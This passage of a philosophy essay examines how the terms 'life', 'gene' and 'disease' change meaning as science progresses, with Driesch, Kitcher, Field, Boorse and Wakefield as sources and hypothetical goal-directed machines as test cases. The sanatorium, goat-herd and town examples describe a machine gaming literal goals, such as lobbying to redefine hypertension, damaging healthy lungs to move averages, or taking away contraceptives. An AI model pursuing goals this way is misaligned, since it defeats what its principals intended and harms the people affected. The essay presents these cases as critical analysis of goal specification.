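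Driesch had considered a chemical gradient and rejected it. He doubted that differences in strength alone could produce distinct organs. He also argued that signals coming independently from the two ends of a fragment would produce structures of normal size at each end and nothing in the middle. A simple model shows how a gradient can avoid both problems. Suppose an embryo of length L keeps the concentration of some chemical at 90 units at one end and 0 at the other. If the chemical diffuses steadily between them, its concentration at distance x from the first end is

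c(x) = 90(1 − x/L).

In a simple model, cells form a head where the concentration is above 60, a trunk where it is between 30 and 60, and a tail where it is below 30. In an embryo 0.3 millimetres long, each region is 0.1 millimetres long. If an experimenter cuts the embryo in half and the ends of the fragment return to 90 and 0, each region is 0.05 millimetres long. The fragment forms a whole animal at half the length, with every cell following the same rule as before. Real embryos are much more complicated, but this model is a physical mechanism of the kind Driesch argued was impossible.

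Molecular biologists then found something very like Driesch's machine. Nearly every cell in an animal carries a complete copy of the animal's DNA, so each half of a divided embryo still has complete copies. Cells with the same DNA develop differently because signals turn different genes on and off. To adapt Driesch's comparison, each workman has a full set of drawings for the bridge and works out from his position which page to use.

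Meanwhile, biochemists learned to carry out in test tubes many reactions that had seemed to require living cells. Biologists still cannot explain many aspects of development, but they no longer expect a vital force to explain them.

Causal descriptivism implies that there is no entelechy, rather than that "entelechy" named DNA and its associated signals all along. These do much of what Driesch wanted entelechy to do, but he introduced the word for something that is not an arrangement of physical and chemical parts, and DNA is such an arrangement.

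### Biologists without a definition of life

In *The Mechanistic Conception of Life*, the biologist Jacques Loeb asked whether physics and chemistry could ultimately explain life, which he described as "the sum of all life phenomena". Unlike Driesch, he was hopeful, but both could agree that a sea urchin was alive. They disagreed about what explained this, so people could keep using the word "life" after one side lost.

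Biologists still disagree about how to define "life". Machery (2011), in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life*, argues that they should stop trying. A definition must be of either the folk concept or a scientific one, and Machery thinks psychological evidence shows that the folk concept cannot be defined. On one theory of concepts described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people sort things by features that most, but not all, members of a category share. If "life" works like this, no list of necessary and sufficient conditions will match what people mean by it.

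Machery allows that defining life as a scientific concept may be possible, but thinks it is pointless. Evolutionary biologists, astrobiologists and researchers in artificial life propose definitions that seem impossible to reconcile. A group could settle on one for its own use, but this would not show that the others were wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of defining life as "carbon-based reproducing entities". This would exclude silicon-based life by definition, and anyone who thought such life possible would reject the definition.

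Bich and Green (2018), in *Is defining life pointless?*, reply that definitions can be useful in particular kinds of research even if biologists never agree on one. For instance, a team designing a probe to look for life on Mars must decide what the probe should measure and which results would count as a discovery. This is a good reason to think that defining life isn't pointless. But Machery could accept that the team needs a working definition and still deny that the definition tells us what life is.

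Dupré (2025) also expects no definition of life to succeed, and connects this with the difference between things, which have sharp boundaries, and processes, which may not. We can count the storms in a year, although nobody can say exactly where each began or ended. Similarly, people can recognise many living things without being able to say exactly what counts as alive.

### The aims of a sanatorium

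Suppose an admirer of Driesch founded a sanatorium in 1910 to increase its patients' vital force and to protect living things on its grounds.

If "vital force" means entelechy, the first aim cannot be achieved, because there is no entelechy to increase. The aim was doubtful even on Driesch's theory, since entelechy was not a form of energy and it is unclear how a patient could have more of it. If a machine took the phrase to mean whatever really makes bodies grow, it might try to give patients as many dividing cells as possible, and count a fast-growing tumour as a success. The nurses could do better by ignoring the phrase and continuing to provide rest and good food. They wanted the patients to get stronger, and they didn't need a theory of life to see whether that was happening.

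The sanatorium's second aim, to protect living things, still refers to something. A groundskeeper in 1910 would have protected the oaks and the herons, as would one today, though neither could define life. It remains unsettled whether some things count as alive. Viruses can reproduce only inside a host's cells. Dormant bacterial spores may show almost no activity for years and then start growing again. Researchers are also trying to build synthetic cells from non-living components, and may disagree about when they have succeeded. The sanatorium could try to settle these cases by defining living things as "carbon-based reproducing entities", but that would leave a sterile mule in its stable unprotected.

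Bacteria are a bigger practical problem. The staff kill huge numbers of them whenever they sterilise a scalpel, and the founder surely never meant to forbid this. A machine that took the second aim literally would stop the staff from doing it. A better definition of life would not help, because bacteria are clearly alive.

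## The gene before and after molecular biology

Biologists can manage without a definition of life because they mostly agree about which things are alive. Managing without a definition of a gene is harder, because two competent biologists can disagree about how many genes the same stretch of DNA contains. What biologists count as a gene has changed several times and still varies between fields, but nobody has concluded that genes do not exist.

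### Johannsen's word

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen coined "gene" in 1909, shortening Hugo de Vries's "pangene". De Vries's word belonged to a theory about particles of heredity, and Johannsen wanted one that did not depend on any theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene*, he meant only that "something" in the reproductive cells helps to determine a property of the organism. This description is so minimal that later discoveries could hardly show that nothing fits it. Driesch's "entelechy", by contrast, was supposed to name something neither physical nor chemical.

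Geneticists identified genes by breeding. When Gregor Mendel crossed two varieties of pea that differed in one trait, all the offspring resembled one parent. In the next generation, the other parent's trait reappeared in about a quarter of the plants. Geneticists explain this by supposing that each plant has two copies of a gene and passes on one of them at random. The two copies can be different versions, called alleles. A dominant allele affects the trait even if the plant has only one copy of it, while a recessive allele does so only if both copies are that version. In this Mendelian sense, a gene is whatever makes a heritable difference to a trait, so Mendel could not have detected any genes if every pea plant had been alike.

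From 1910 Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students bred fruit flies and found that some traits were usually, but not always, inherited together. They inferred that genes lie in a line along the chromosomes, the threadlike structures in a cell's nucleus, and that paired chromosomes sometimes exchange pieces (recombination). The closer together two genes are, the less often an exchange separates them, so Morgan's group could map their positions from breeding records. They also found that most genes affect many traits and most traits depend on many genes. A "gene for white eyes" is therefore only a gene in which some difference turns a fly's eyes white.

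### Where one gene ends and the next begins

Kitcher (1982) argues in *Genes* that geneticists were talking about pieces of chromosome from the start, even those who did not believe it. They disagreed about how to divide a chromosome into genes. In 1913 Morgan's student Alfred Sturtevant found that two mutations affecting eye colour, white and eosin, never seemed to separate, and concluded that they were alleles of one gene. If he had bred enough flies, he would probably have seen them separate, so he was mistaken if a gene is a segment within which recombination never occurs. But other geneticists later cited white and eosin as two different changes to the same gene, and in doing so used "gene" for a segment that included both.

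In the 1950s Seymour Benzer separated these uses by studying a virus that infects bacteria. He used the cis-trans test, which is easiest to follow in an organism with two copies of each chromosome. Suppose it has two harmful recessive mutations. If both are on the same copy, the other copy is intact and the organism is normal. If there is one on each copy and both damage the same functional unit, neither copy has a working version of that unit and the organism is abnormal. If they damage different units, each copy supplies what the other lacks, so the organism is normal. Benzer's virus has only one copy of its genetic material, so he infected bacteria with two mutant strains at once.

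Benzer called the functional unit a cistron. He found that mutations could occur at many sites within one cistron and that recombination could separate these mutations. He therefore introduced two more words, "muton" for the smallest unit that can mutate and "recon" for the smallest that recombination can exchange. Portin (2002), in *Historical Development of the Concept of the Gene*, says that biologists came to identify both with nucleotides, the links of the DNA chain, each carrying one of four chemical bases. Cells read these bases in threes, and each triplet specifies one amino acid in a protein. A protein chain of 300 amino acids therefore needs at least 900 bases, but a mutation may change only one.

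Historians and philosophers disagree about how far this overturned earlier beliefs. Portin says classical geneticists thought of the gene as an indivisible unit of function, mutation and recombination. Kitcher had criticised similar accounts twenty years earlier. He argued that few classical geneticists thought a mutation had to change the whole gene, and that Hermann Muller, who studied mutation more than anyone, repeatedly denied it. Kitcher's evidence is more specific, and his account seems more reliable. Benzer gave precise tests for distinctions that some geneticists had already begun to make.

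Even the cistron depends on what counts as a normal organism. "Leaky" mutations alter a protein but leave it working fairly well. An organism with two leaky mutations in the same cistron, one on each chromosome copy, may look normal, and the test would wrongly assign the mutations to different cistrons. Biologists can avoid the error by examining the proteins directly, but this extends the idea of a trait far beyond examples like the colour of a pea. Kitcher concludes that different choices about which effects to examine give different genes, and that biologists can have "genes to suit all comers".

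### Whether molecular biology reduced genetics

James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953, and within fifteen years biologists had worked out which triplets specify which amino acids. Schaffner took this to be a reduction in progress, of the corrected kind he thought typical of science. He expected that Mendelian genes would turn out to be DNA sequences and that molecular biology would explain generalisations such as those about dominance.

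David Hull objected in the 1970s that the relations between Mendelian and molecular kinds are many-to-many. One Mendelian pattern can have many molecular causes. Beta-thalassaemia, for example, is an inherited anaemia, usually recessive, that results from faults in the gene for one of the proteins in haemoglobin. Some of the mutations cut the protein short, while others lie outside the coding sequence and reduce the amount of protein that cells make. One molecular change can also fit more than one Mendelian pattern. The sickle-cell mutation changes a single base in the same gene. People with one copy rarely have anaemia, so the mutation is recessive as a cause of anaemia. But their red blood cells deform in a laboratory test that removes oxygen, and the mutation is dominant for that trait. A bridge law would have to define dominance in molecular terms, and no single molecular property seems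 to correspond to it.

Hull's argument resembles the argument from multiple realisation about temperature and allows a similar reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alexander Rosenberg argued that there can be no Mendelian difference without a molecular one, so Mendelian facts could consist entirely of molecular facts even if nobody can derive one theory from the other. Kimbrough (1979), in *On the Reduction of Genetics to Molecular Biology*, looked for a derivation in what should have been the easiest case, a group of bacterial genes for digesting milk sugar. Geneticists already had the complete sequences of two of these genes, yet Kimbrough found that Nagel's formal conditions did not apply.

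Kitcher (1984), in *1953 and All That*, made three objections to reduction. The first was that classical genetics has no laws of the kind Nagel's model requires. Mendel's rule that different genes are inherited independently, for example, fails for genes close together on a chromosome. The second was that no bridge law can state in molecular terms what it is to be a gene. The third was that molecular details would not improve the explanations geneticists already had. For example, genes on different chromosomes are inherited independently because pairs of chromosomes line up and separate independently when reproductive cells form, and a list of the molecules involved would not explain this better. Rosenberg (1997), in *Reductionism Redux*, sets out the reasoning behind the third objection, which is that the molecular processes may differ from case to case, and what the cases have in common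 explains the pattern of inheritance.

Kitcher thought the division between classical and molecular genetics reflected levels of organisation in nature. According to *Reduction and Instrumentalism in Genetics*, Rosenberg replied that Kitcher had shown only that reducing classical genetics to molecular genetics is beyond human intellectual powers.

Kenneth Waters took another approach in the 1990s, pointing out that classical genetics and molecular biology both use differences in genes to explain differences between organisms. A classical geneticist attributes the difference between white-eyed and red-eyed flies to a difference at one place on a chromosome, and a molecular biologist can find that difference in the DNA and trace its effects. Waters's answer to the problem of bridge laws, as Weber explains in *Reference, Truth, and Biological Kinds*, is that the DNA a molecular biologist means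 by "gene" depends on the product under discussion, so the word can have a definite meaning in each context even if that meaning varies between contexts.

Waters seems right about particular differences such as eye colour, where molecular biologists can say much more than Morgan could. He answers Kitcher's point about inheritance less well, since the movements of chromosomes still explain Mendel's ratios. The reduction is therefore partial. Breeders and doctors still trace genes through family trees much as Morgan's students did, which counts against Michael Ruse's 1971 argument that molecular genetics had simply replaced the older theory.

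### Complications in the molecular gene

For a time in the 1960s, a gene seemed to be a continuous stretch of DNA that specifies one protein chain. Biologists could recognise one by its open reading frame, a run of triplets that begins with a start signal and ends with a stop signal. Later discoveries made genes much more complicated to define.

In animals and plants, a cell usually copies a gene into RNA, cuts out some segments and joins the rest, which are called exons. It can often join them in more than one way. Suppose a gene has four exons, and cells always keep the first and last but may leave out either or both of the middle two. The gene then yields four different proteins. Cells sometimes even join exons from different chromosomes.

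Genes can also overlap. Cells read bases in threes, so the same sequence gives different triplets depending on where reading starts. CATGGATGC gives CAT, GGA, TGC from the first base, but ATG, GAT from the second. Some viruses use this to encode two unrelated proteins in the same stretch of DNA.

Other stretches of DNA regulate genes without coding for anything. François Jacob and Jacques Monod showed that bacteria switch off their genes for digesting milk sugar when a protein binds to the DNA nearby. A mutation in such a region can change a trait as much as a mutation in the coding sequence, so a breeder would count it as a difference in a gene. A molecular biologist might say that the gene is intact and only its switch is broken. RNA genes produce RNA that does a job in the cell but never specifies a protein. The Human Genome Project found about 23,000 protein-coding genes, a surprisingly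 low count that excluded RNA genes.

In 2003 biologists began ENCODE, a project to catalogue all the functional parts of the human genome. They found that overlaps and scattered segments are normal. In 2007 Mark Gerstein and colleagues proposed counting as one gene all the stretches of DNA that together code for "a coherent set" of functional products, even if the products overlap. Applying this definition means starting with the products and working back to the DNA. The four proteins in the example above share exons, so all four exons together make up one gene. The definition includes RNA genes but excludes regulatory regions.

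The definition covers the awkward cases, but someone has to decide when a set of products is coherent and which products are functional. It has not displaced the older definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that different groups of biologists prefer different concepts of the gene. People who label genes in databases, for instance, still rely largely on the open reading frame.

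### Partial reference

A causal theorist might say that "gene" has always named the same thing, as "water" has, and that biologists have just learned more about it. Weber tests this by asking whether the word already covered bacterial genes in 1940. Bacteria have no chromosomes of the kind Morgan studied and do not follow Mendel's laws. When Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed in 1943 that bacteria mutate at random, they warned that the resemblance to mutations in higher organisms might be merely formal.

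On the causal theory, the word "gene" would cover bacterial genes if they are of the same kind as the fly genes that served as samples. But a piece of DNA is a gene only because of what it does in a suitable cell, and Weber argues that nobody can pick out a function just by pointing. If someone points to his chest and says that a heart is whatever does the same as the thing thumping there, the word "heart" might cover anything that thumps or gives off heat, unless he adds that he means pumping blood. Morgan could not have added that he meant specifying proteins, because nobody knew then that genes did so. This is a version of the qua problem. It is harder to solve for genes than for water, because scientists can discover the structure of a sample, but a sample has many functions and pointing to it doesn't settle which one the speaker means.

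Hartry Field proposed in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) that a term can refer partially to each of two things without referring determinately to either. His main example was "mass" in Newton's physics. In relativity there are two quantities it might name. Proper mass, m₀, is the same however fast a body moves, while relativistic mass, m, increases with its speed v:

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²),

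where c is the speed of light. At six-tenths of the speed of light, a body with a proper mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. Newtonians believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. They also believed that a body's mass does not depend on its motion, which is true only of proper mass. At ordinary speeds the two are almost equal, so nothing Newtonians did with the word favoured one over the other.

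If both quantities fit Newton's theory equally well, Lewis's rule implies that "mass" named nothing. Under Field's less drastic rule, a sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise has no definite truth value. "The Earth has less mass than the Sun" is therefore true, as Newtonians thought, but "momentum is mass times velocity" is neither true nor false.

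Field thought that "gene" had likewise referred partially to Benzer's units of function, mutation and recombination. This is less convincing than his account of "mass". Muller's claim that a mutation need not change the whole gene, for example, is true of cistrons, the units of function, but false of mutons, since a muton is the smallest thing that can mutate. On Field's rule, the claim was neither true nor false, but Muller seems to have been right. McLeish would count a sentence as true if it is true on at least one reading, which makes Muller right but also anyone who contradicted him.

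Weber doubts that partial reference is needed here. He suggests that Morgan's "gene" referred fully to a narrower group, the genes of fruit flies and similar organisms. On this reading, Morgan's generalisations about inheritance are largely true, and bacteria are not exceptions to them. This seems a better account of Morgan than Field's, but it does not settle where each of the fly's genes begins and ends. On that question, "gene" may well have been as indeterminate as "mass".

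Partial reference therefore describes part of the history of the word "gene" better than either elimination or reduction to one molecular kind. It is less useful for describing current usage, because biologists now know the differences between the things the word can refer to and can usually say which they mean. Kitcher's view that the word refers to different things on different occasions fits their practice better, since they still use it for several of the things the old term covered.

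Something similar has happened to "homology", biologists' word for a correspondence between body parts. Evolutionary biologists use it to compare species, as when they match a bat's wing with a human arm. Developmental biologists also apply it to repeated parts of a single animal, such as the bones of its spine. Brigandt (2005), in *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change*, argues that neither samples nor descriptions fully account for this difference, and that biologists' purposes in using a concept help to fix what it refers to. If he is right, people who use "gene" in stating a goal can make the goal more definite by saying what they want the genes for.

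### Preserving the genes of a wild herd

Suppose a wildlife agency has orders to preserve all the genes of 200 wild goats on an island. If it counts genes as biologists do when they say humans have about 23,000, a single healthy pair would carry nearly all of them, and the agency could let the other 198 goats die. Whoever gave the order presumably also wanted to keep the different alleles, but even then it is unclear what the agency should do.

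If genes are DNA sequences, the agency should take a tissue sample from every goat and freeze it. This would preserve rare variants more reliably than breeding could. If the agency instead moved 50 unrelated goats, chosen at random, to a reserve, they would carry 100 copies of each gene, and the chance of missing an allele that makes up 1 per cent of the copies in the herd would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. But once the samples were safely frozen, the agency would have met its goal even if every goat on the island then died.

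If the agency cares about functional products, it needs living goats whose cells make all the proteins and RNA molecules that the herd now makes. It could ignore differences in DNA that leave these products unchanged. It could also breed out an allele that makes no working product, so long as the goats kept a working version of the gene. If such an allele makes some goats white, the herd could lose its white goats without losing anything the agency had to preserve.

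If genes are whatever makes a heritable difference to a trait, the agency must keep the white goats. It must also preserve variants in regulatory regions, which Gerstein's definition leaves out. But it would have no reason to protect a gene identical in every goat, however vital, except to keep the goats alive. It would also struggle to find all the differences, because some appear only in certain conditions. An allele that helps goats survive drought may have no visible effect in wet years.

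Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, describes a similar difficulty for a program that analyses genes and then learns that they have more basic parts than its programmers knew. A program managing the herd could learn all of modern genetics and still be unable to choose between these policies, because geneticists use "gene" in all three ways. It would need to know why the agency wants the genes. For a museum that wants a record of the herd, the freezer could be enough. If the agency wants the goats to survive diseases that have not yet reached the island, it should keep as many living goats as the island can feed, because it cannot tell which alleles will matter.

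## Health and disease

Biologists disagree about how to divide DNA into genes, but none of them thinks a stretch of DNA must be good or bad for someone to count as a gene. Calling a condition a disease, however, may involve a judgment of that kind. Naturalists hold that biomedical scientists can discover which conditions are diseases without judging whether they are bad. Normativists hold that "disease" is value-laden, meaning that anyone who applies the word is partly judging what is bad for people. If normativists are right, someone whose goal is to reduce disease cannot learn from physiology alone what the goal requires.

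### Disease as subnormal function

The best-known naturalist account is Christopher Boorse's biostatistical theory. In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), Boorse starts from the medical maxim that health is the absence of disease, and tries to say what a disease is. He uses the word broadly, to include injuries and birth defects, because otherwise someone could be dead from an injury and still count as perfectly healthy. He argues that being undesirable does not make a condition a disease. Being short may spoil someone's life more than a minor allergy does, but medical texts do not list it as a disease. They do list cowpox, although catching it could save a person's life in a smallpox epidemic. He also rejects the idea that a disease is whatever doctors treat, since they prescribe contraceptives without regarding fertility as a disease.

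Boorse defines health relative to a reference class, a group of organisms with the same functional design. He takes this to be an age group of one sex of a species, such as girls aged seven to nine. The normal function of a part of the body is the contribution it typically makes, in that class, to an individual's survival and reproduction. A heart's function is therefore to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound. Someone is healthy if every part is ready to perform all its normal functions on typical occasions with at least typical efficiency. A disease is an internal state that reduces some functional ability below typical efficiency.

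If e is the efficiency with which a person's organ performs a function, and μ is the average for the reference class, the person has a disease when

e < μ − d,

where d is some distance below the average. Unusually high efficiency is no disease, so a distance runner's heart is healthy. Boorse admits that people can choose d only by convention, but he thinks this rarely matters, because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard.

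The theory explains some distinctions that are hard to explain in terms of harm. Haemophilia is a disease and the inability to regrow a lost leg is not, because human blood typically clots and human legs do not typically grow back. Similarly, a person who makes no insulin has a disease, but a person who makes no vitamin C does not, because no human makes it. Boorse can draw these distinctions without claiming that clotting or insulin is good, so he concludes that the concept of disease is free of values.

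### Choosing whom to compare

Old age is a problem for Boorse's theory. He compares eighty-year-olds with others of the same age and sex, so a decline with internal causes that is typical at that age counts as normal. But medical authors often list such declines as diseases. Boorse called this an anomaly and wondered why doctors do not always treat old age as a stage of life with its own norms, as they do childhood.

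Boorse (2023) explains in *Boundaries of Disease* that doctors diagnose osteoporosis, for example, in a woman over fifty by comparing her bone density with the average for young women. If it is more than 2.5 standard deviations below that average, she has osteoporosis, and if it is between 1 and 2.5 below, she has osteopenia, a milder condition. By this standard, 56 per cent of women over fifty have one or the other. If doctors compared them with women of their own age, most of them would be normal. Boorse says one could revise his theory to count every functional decline after maturity as pathological, but the bone measurements would be the same either way.

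Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argues that this difficulty is general. Suppose unusually heavy drinkers formed a reference class. Their damaged livers would be typical of that class and would count as healthy under Boorse's theory. Boorse has to exclude the class, but he can't justify this by saying that the drinkers' livers are diseased, because his theory uses reference classes to define disease. He requires a class to be "natural" and uniform in design, but Kingma finds no factual reading of this requirement that gives the right result. People with Down's syndrome, for example, occur in nature and resemble one another because of their genes, just as men do. A naturalist might exclude any class whose defining trait lowers its members' chances of surviving or reproducing, but that would rule out old people as well as heavy drinkers, and Boorse wants to keep old people as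 a class.

Kingma's most telling example is homosexuality. Under Boorse's reference classes, homosexuality is a disease because it interferes with the typical reproductive function of men. Boorse accepts this, but adds that this doesn't make homosexuality bad or mean that anyone should treat it. If sexual orientation is added as a reference class, the same theory implies that gay men are healthy. Kingma concludes that the theory is free of values only after someone has chosen the classes.

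Kingma expects Boorse to reply that the altered theory is not about disease. He has made a similar point about his choice of survival and reproduction as the body's goals, saying that the choice to build a house of wood rather than concrete is evaluative but does not make the concept of wood evaluative. This is true, and Kingma accepts it, but it does not help someone who wants to know which of the two concepts the word "disease" expresses, and the facts about gay men are the same on both.

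### Adding harm

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health*, Jerome Wakefield defines a disorder as a harmful dysfunction. A mechanism in the body or mind must fail to perform the function natural selection designed it for, which is a question of fact, and the failure must harm the person, which is partly a question of values. The first condition rules out diagnoses that express only disapproval. In the nineteenth century, the physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that slaves who tried to escape had a disease he called "drapetomania", but it does not meet Wakefield's definition because no mechanism in them had failed. The second condition rules out harmless dysfunctions.

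One objection to Wakefield's definition is that it is hard to find out what a mechanism was naturally selected to do, especially in the mind. Another is that some structures may have evolved as by-products and have no selected function. Under his definition, these structures cannot malfunction, however much trouble they cause.

Tristram Engelhardt, a normativist, thought that doctors list conditions as diseases for many reasons, including pain and even ugliness. One of his examples was vitiligo, a loss of pigment in patches of skin. Boorse replies that pigment absorbs ultraviolet light, so its loss is a dysfunction whether or not anyone finds it ugly. He also objects that Engelhardt's account would fit any list of diseases doctors drew up, so it cannot explain the one they have.

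Rachel Cooper gives a more definite account, in which a disease is a bad thing to have that people judge to require medical attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this does not separate diseases from other misfortunes unless we already know what makes attention medical. Defining it as the kind of attention people give to diseases is circular, while defining it as whatever doctors do includes prescribing contraceptives. Another philosopher, Glackin, answers that normativists need only say that it is morally right to treat some conditions as medical. That may be a good way to decide what hospitals should do, but people ordinarily distinguish a sick person from one who is poor or wicked, and they seem to do so by supposing that something has gone wrong in the sick person's body or mind. Wakefield's combination fits this usage best, though anyone who adopts it must settle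 both what has failed and what counts as harm.

### New facts and new values

Doctors have changed what they count as disease many times, sometimes because of new facts. In most human populations, for instance, people lose the ability to digest milk sugar after weaning. A doctor who had seen this loss only as a complaint in a dairy-farming country would have good reason to stop considering it a disease after learning how common it is. The rare newborn who cannot digest the sugar in its mother's milk would still have a disease.

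Values drove other changes. Most psychiatrists regarded homosexuality as a mental illness until the 1970s. Activists argued that the diagnosis expressed moral disapproval, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychiatrists gave it up because of moral lobbying, not a new discovery. Many naturalists accept that history but say the activists showed that psychiatrists had been breaking their own scientific rules, since they had no good reason to think that anything in gay people had malfunctioned. On this view homosexuality was never a disease. But Boorse, also a naturalist, reaches the opposite conclusion without disputing any fact about gay people, which makes it hard to believe that facts alone decided the matter.

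In American guidelines of 2003, hypertension, or high blood pressure, began at 140/90. The first number is the pressure when the heart beats and the second is the pressure between beats. In 2017 the American Heart Association and eleven other professional bodies lowered the threshold to 130/80. Boorse reports that 31 per cent of adults had hypertension by the older definition, and another 28 per cent had "prehypertension", which began at 120/80. The new threshold moved the upper part of the second group into the first. The change in definition alone therefore raised the share of adults with hypertension from 31 per cent to something below 59 per cent.

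Doctors had learned a good deal about the risks of high blood pressure, but this knowledge did not determine where the threshold should be. Deaths from heart disease and stroke rise steadily from pressures as low as 115/75, with no sudden increase at 130 or 140. The 2017 guidelines described their categories as resting on "a pragmatic interpretation" of the risks and of the benefits of treatment. Clinical trials that measure how many strokes a treatment prevents can't determine how many prevented strokes would justify telling millions more people that they have a disease. Critics feared that the diagnosis would make some of these people anxious and cause others to lose their insurance.

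The World Health Organization considered whether to lower its threshold for impaired fasting glucose, in which blood sugar is above normal but too low for a diagnosis of diabetes. The American Diabetes Association had lowered its own threshold from 6.1 to 5.6 millimoles per litre. If the WHO had followed, the share of Americans with the condition would have risen from 9.5 to 28.5 per cent, and the share of Indians from 10.6 to 37.6 per cent. The WHO declined, partly because it found no evidence that patients would benefit, and it also considered the expense. American guidelines on cholesterol allowed for treating people at lower risk as drugs became cheaper. Boorse objects that if such guidelines define a disease, whether a patient has it depends on how much it costs to cure.

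### What complete knowledge would leave open

Chemists could settle most questions about what counts as water because their samples had a common composition, but examples of disease such as malaria, a broken leg and colour blindness share nothing comparable. *Health and disease between naturalism and normativism* (Thorell 2023) reports that, on the standard picture, naturalists take "disease" to pick out a natural kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they need not. "Disease" could be like "weed", a word that groups natural kinds together because of a human interest in them.

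Boorse takes from the philosopher Peter Schwartz the example of a woman of sixty with a blood pressure of 150/80. Suppose physiologists knew everything about her, including how her body regulates the pressure, what it is doing to her arteries, and how likely she is to have a stroke with and without a drug. Her pressure is normal compared with that of women her age today, since it is close to their median. But it is far too high compared with that of people in hunter-gatherer societies, where the median at sixty is about 110/70. More physiology would not settle which comparison to make. Chemists also left a question open about heavy water, but hardly anyone had ever seen that liquid, whereas the question about blood pressure affects about half the women of her age.

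Boorse answers that the boundary of dysfunction is a matter of fact, and that values enter only when people decide whom to treat. He calls the official categories of hypertension, high cholesterol and diabetes "treatment classes, not disease classes". Doctors may have excellent reasons to prescribe this woman a drug, but a risk of disease is not itself a disease, just as a person at risk of dying is not dead. In one study castrated men lived 13.5 years longer on average than other men in the same conditions, yet no one calls testicles pathological. If high pressure has already impaired the function of the woman's arteries, that damage is the disease. Boorse would use a long stretch of the species' history for the comparison, and is willing to conclude that almost everyone alive has something wrong with them.

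This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a drug's price can make a person ill. It is a weaker answer to Kingma, because someone still has to choose the stretch of history, the groups within it and the distance d. Boorse allowed in 1977 that disease might be value-laden in a minimal way if people's values led them to set d differently for different functions. He is right that an organ's failure to do what organs of its type usually do is a fact. But such facts are compatible with several boundaries between health and disease, and people have chosen between them partly by considering what they wanted the boundary for.

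### Doing without the word

Some philosophers would rather drop the concept. Hesslow argued in 1993 that it is irrelevant to most clinical decisions, which concern how to improve a patient's condition. In *Health and Disease* (2009), Ereshefsky proposes replacing talk of health and disease with state descriptions, which describe the condition of a person's body or mind, and normative claims about which conditions people value or disvalue. A doctor could then tell the woman of sixty what her blood pressure is and how it is likely to affect her, and discuss separately how much she wants to avoid a stroke.

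This is a mild form of elimination, since Hesslow and Ereshefsky do not doubt that conditions such as malaria exist. Nordenfelt (1993), in *On the relevance and importance of the notion of disease*, defends the concept because decisions about what counts as a disease have important ethical, social and economic consequences. An insurer, for instance, may refuse to pay for a drug unless the patient has a diagnosis. This is a stronger reason to define "disease" carefully in an insurance contract than to use the word in stating a goal, since the person setting the goal could say directly which conditions to prevent.

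Lalumera suggests that philosophers should help institutions find concepts of health that suit their objectives. This is sensible advice for an institution that knows its objectives, but it would be circular for one whose stated objective is "less disease", because the meaning of that objective depends on which concept of disease the institution chooses.

### Minimising disease in a town

Suppose a town instructs a machine to minimise disease among its 10,000 adults. At a blood pressure threshold of 140/90, about 3,100 of them have hypertension if the town resembles the country as a whole. The machine could help them exercise and remember their pills. It could also persuade the council to change the definition of hypertension. When American doctors lowered the threshold for the first number from 160 to 140, the number of cases rose by 35 per cent, so reversing the change would remove about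 a quarter of cases. About 800 people in the town would no longer have hypertension under the new definition, but they would have as many strokes as before.

Boorse claims that eliminating disease is "uniquely describable in advance of normative decisions". His definition stops the machine from gaining by a change in official thresholds, but the machine could find other methods if the averages came from the town's present population. Suppose that lung function averages 100 on some scale, with a standard deviation of 10, and that anyone more than 20 points below the average has a disease. About 230 people in the town would then have one. If the machine improved everyone's lungs by 15 points, the average would also rise by 15, and those 230 people would still have a disease. If it instead damaged the lungs of all the healthy people by 10 points, the average would fall to about 90, and most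 of the 230 would count as healthy. Boorse can rule this out because he counts damage from the environment as disease even when everyone has it, and he would take the average from the history of the species.

He has a harder time saying what the machine should do when it cannot eliminate all disease. He notes that freedom from all disease is the same state however doctors classify diseases. But the town will never be free of all disease, and a count of what remains depends on whether a rash and the infection causing it are one disease or two. The machine would also have to decide how much more a cancer matters than a wart.

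The most serious problem is that Boorse's theory was never meant to guide treatment. He can call homosexuality a disease and add that nobody needs to treat it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would also have to say that a woman on the contraceptive pill has given herself a disease, though it does not make her ill. The town's instruction, however, makes every disease something to get rid of. A machine that followed it would have a reason to take away women's contraceptive pills and to try to change the sexual orientation of gay residents.

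Wakefield's definition would normally prevent both, since neither condition has to harm anyone. But if harm depends on what people mind, the machine could reduce disease by persuading residents with bad knees that walking doesn't matter much to them.

The town could follow Ereshefsky and state what it wants in different terms, such as fewer strokes, less pain and more years in which people can look after themselves. The machine would then gain nothing by moving a threshold. Doctors could tell the council how many strokes a daily pill would prevent, but the council would still have to decide how many people should take it to prevent one stroke.

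## Whales, bees and the word "fish" in law

Legislators write statutes mostly in ordinary words, and a statute can stay in force long after scientists reclassify the things those words name. When someone refuses to pay a tax or penalty, a court has to decide whether the word covers the thing in dispute. Court records therefore show what people have done with a goal term when scientific classification changed.

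### Three barrels of whale oil

In the 1810s New York had a law to protect the public from contaminated oil. Inspectors had to gauge, inspect and brand all fish oil sold there, and could charge anyone who did not comply a penalty of $25 a barrel. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, Samuel Judd bought three barrels of uninspected whale oil, and James Maurice, an inspector, sued him for the $75 penalty. Judd argued that whale oil was not fish oil. A jury in the Mayor's Court of New York City heard the case on the last two days of 1818.

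Maurice's lawyers cited scripture and produced evidence that people commonly understood "fish oil" to include whale oil. Judd's side relied on Samuel Mitchill, a former United States senator and a professor of natural history and chemistry at Columbia, who testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". He said that only politicians and lawyers still claimed otherwise. In *Trying Leviathan*, a history of the case, Burnett (2007) presents it as a contest between the new science of taxonomy and a popular belief supported by the Bible.

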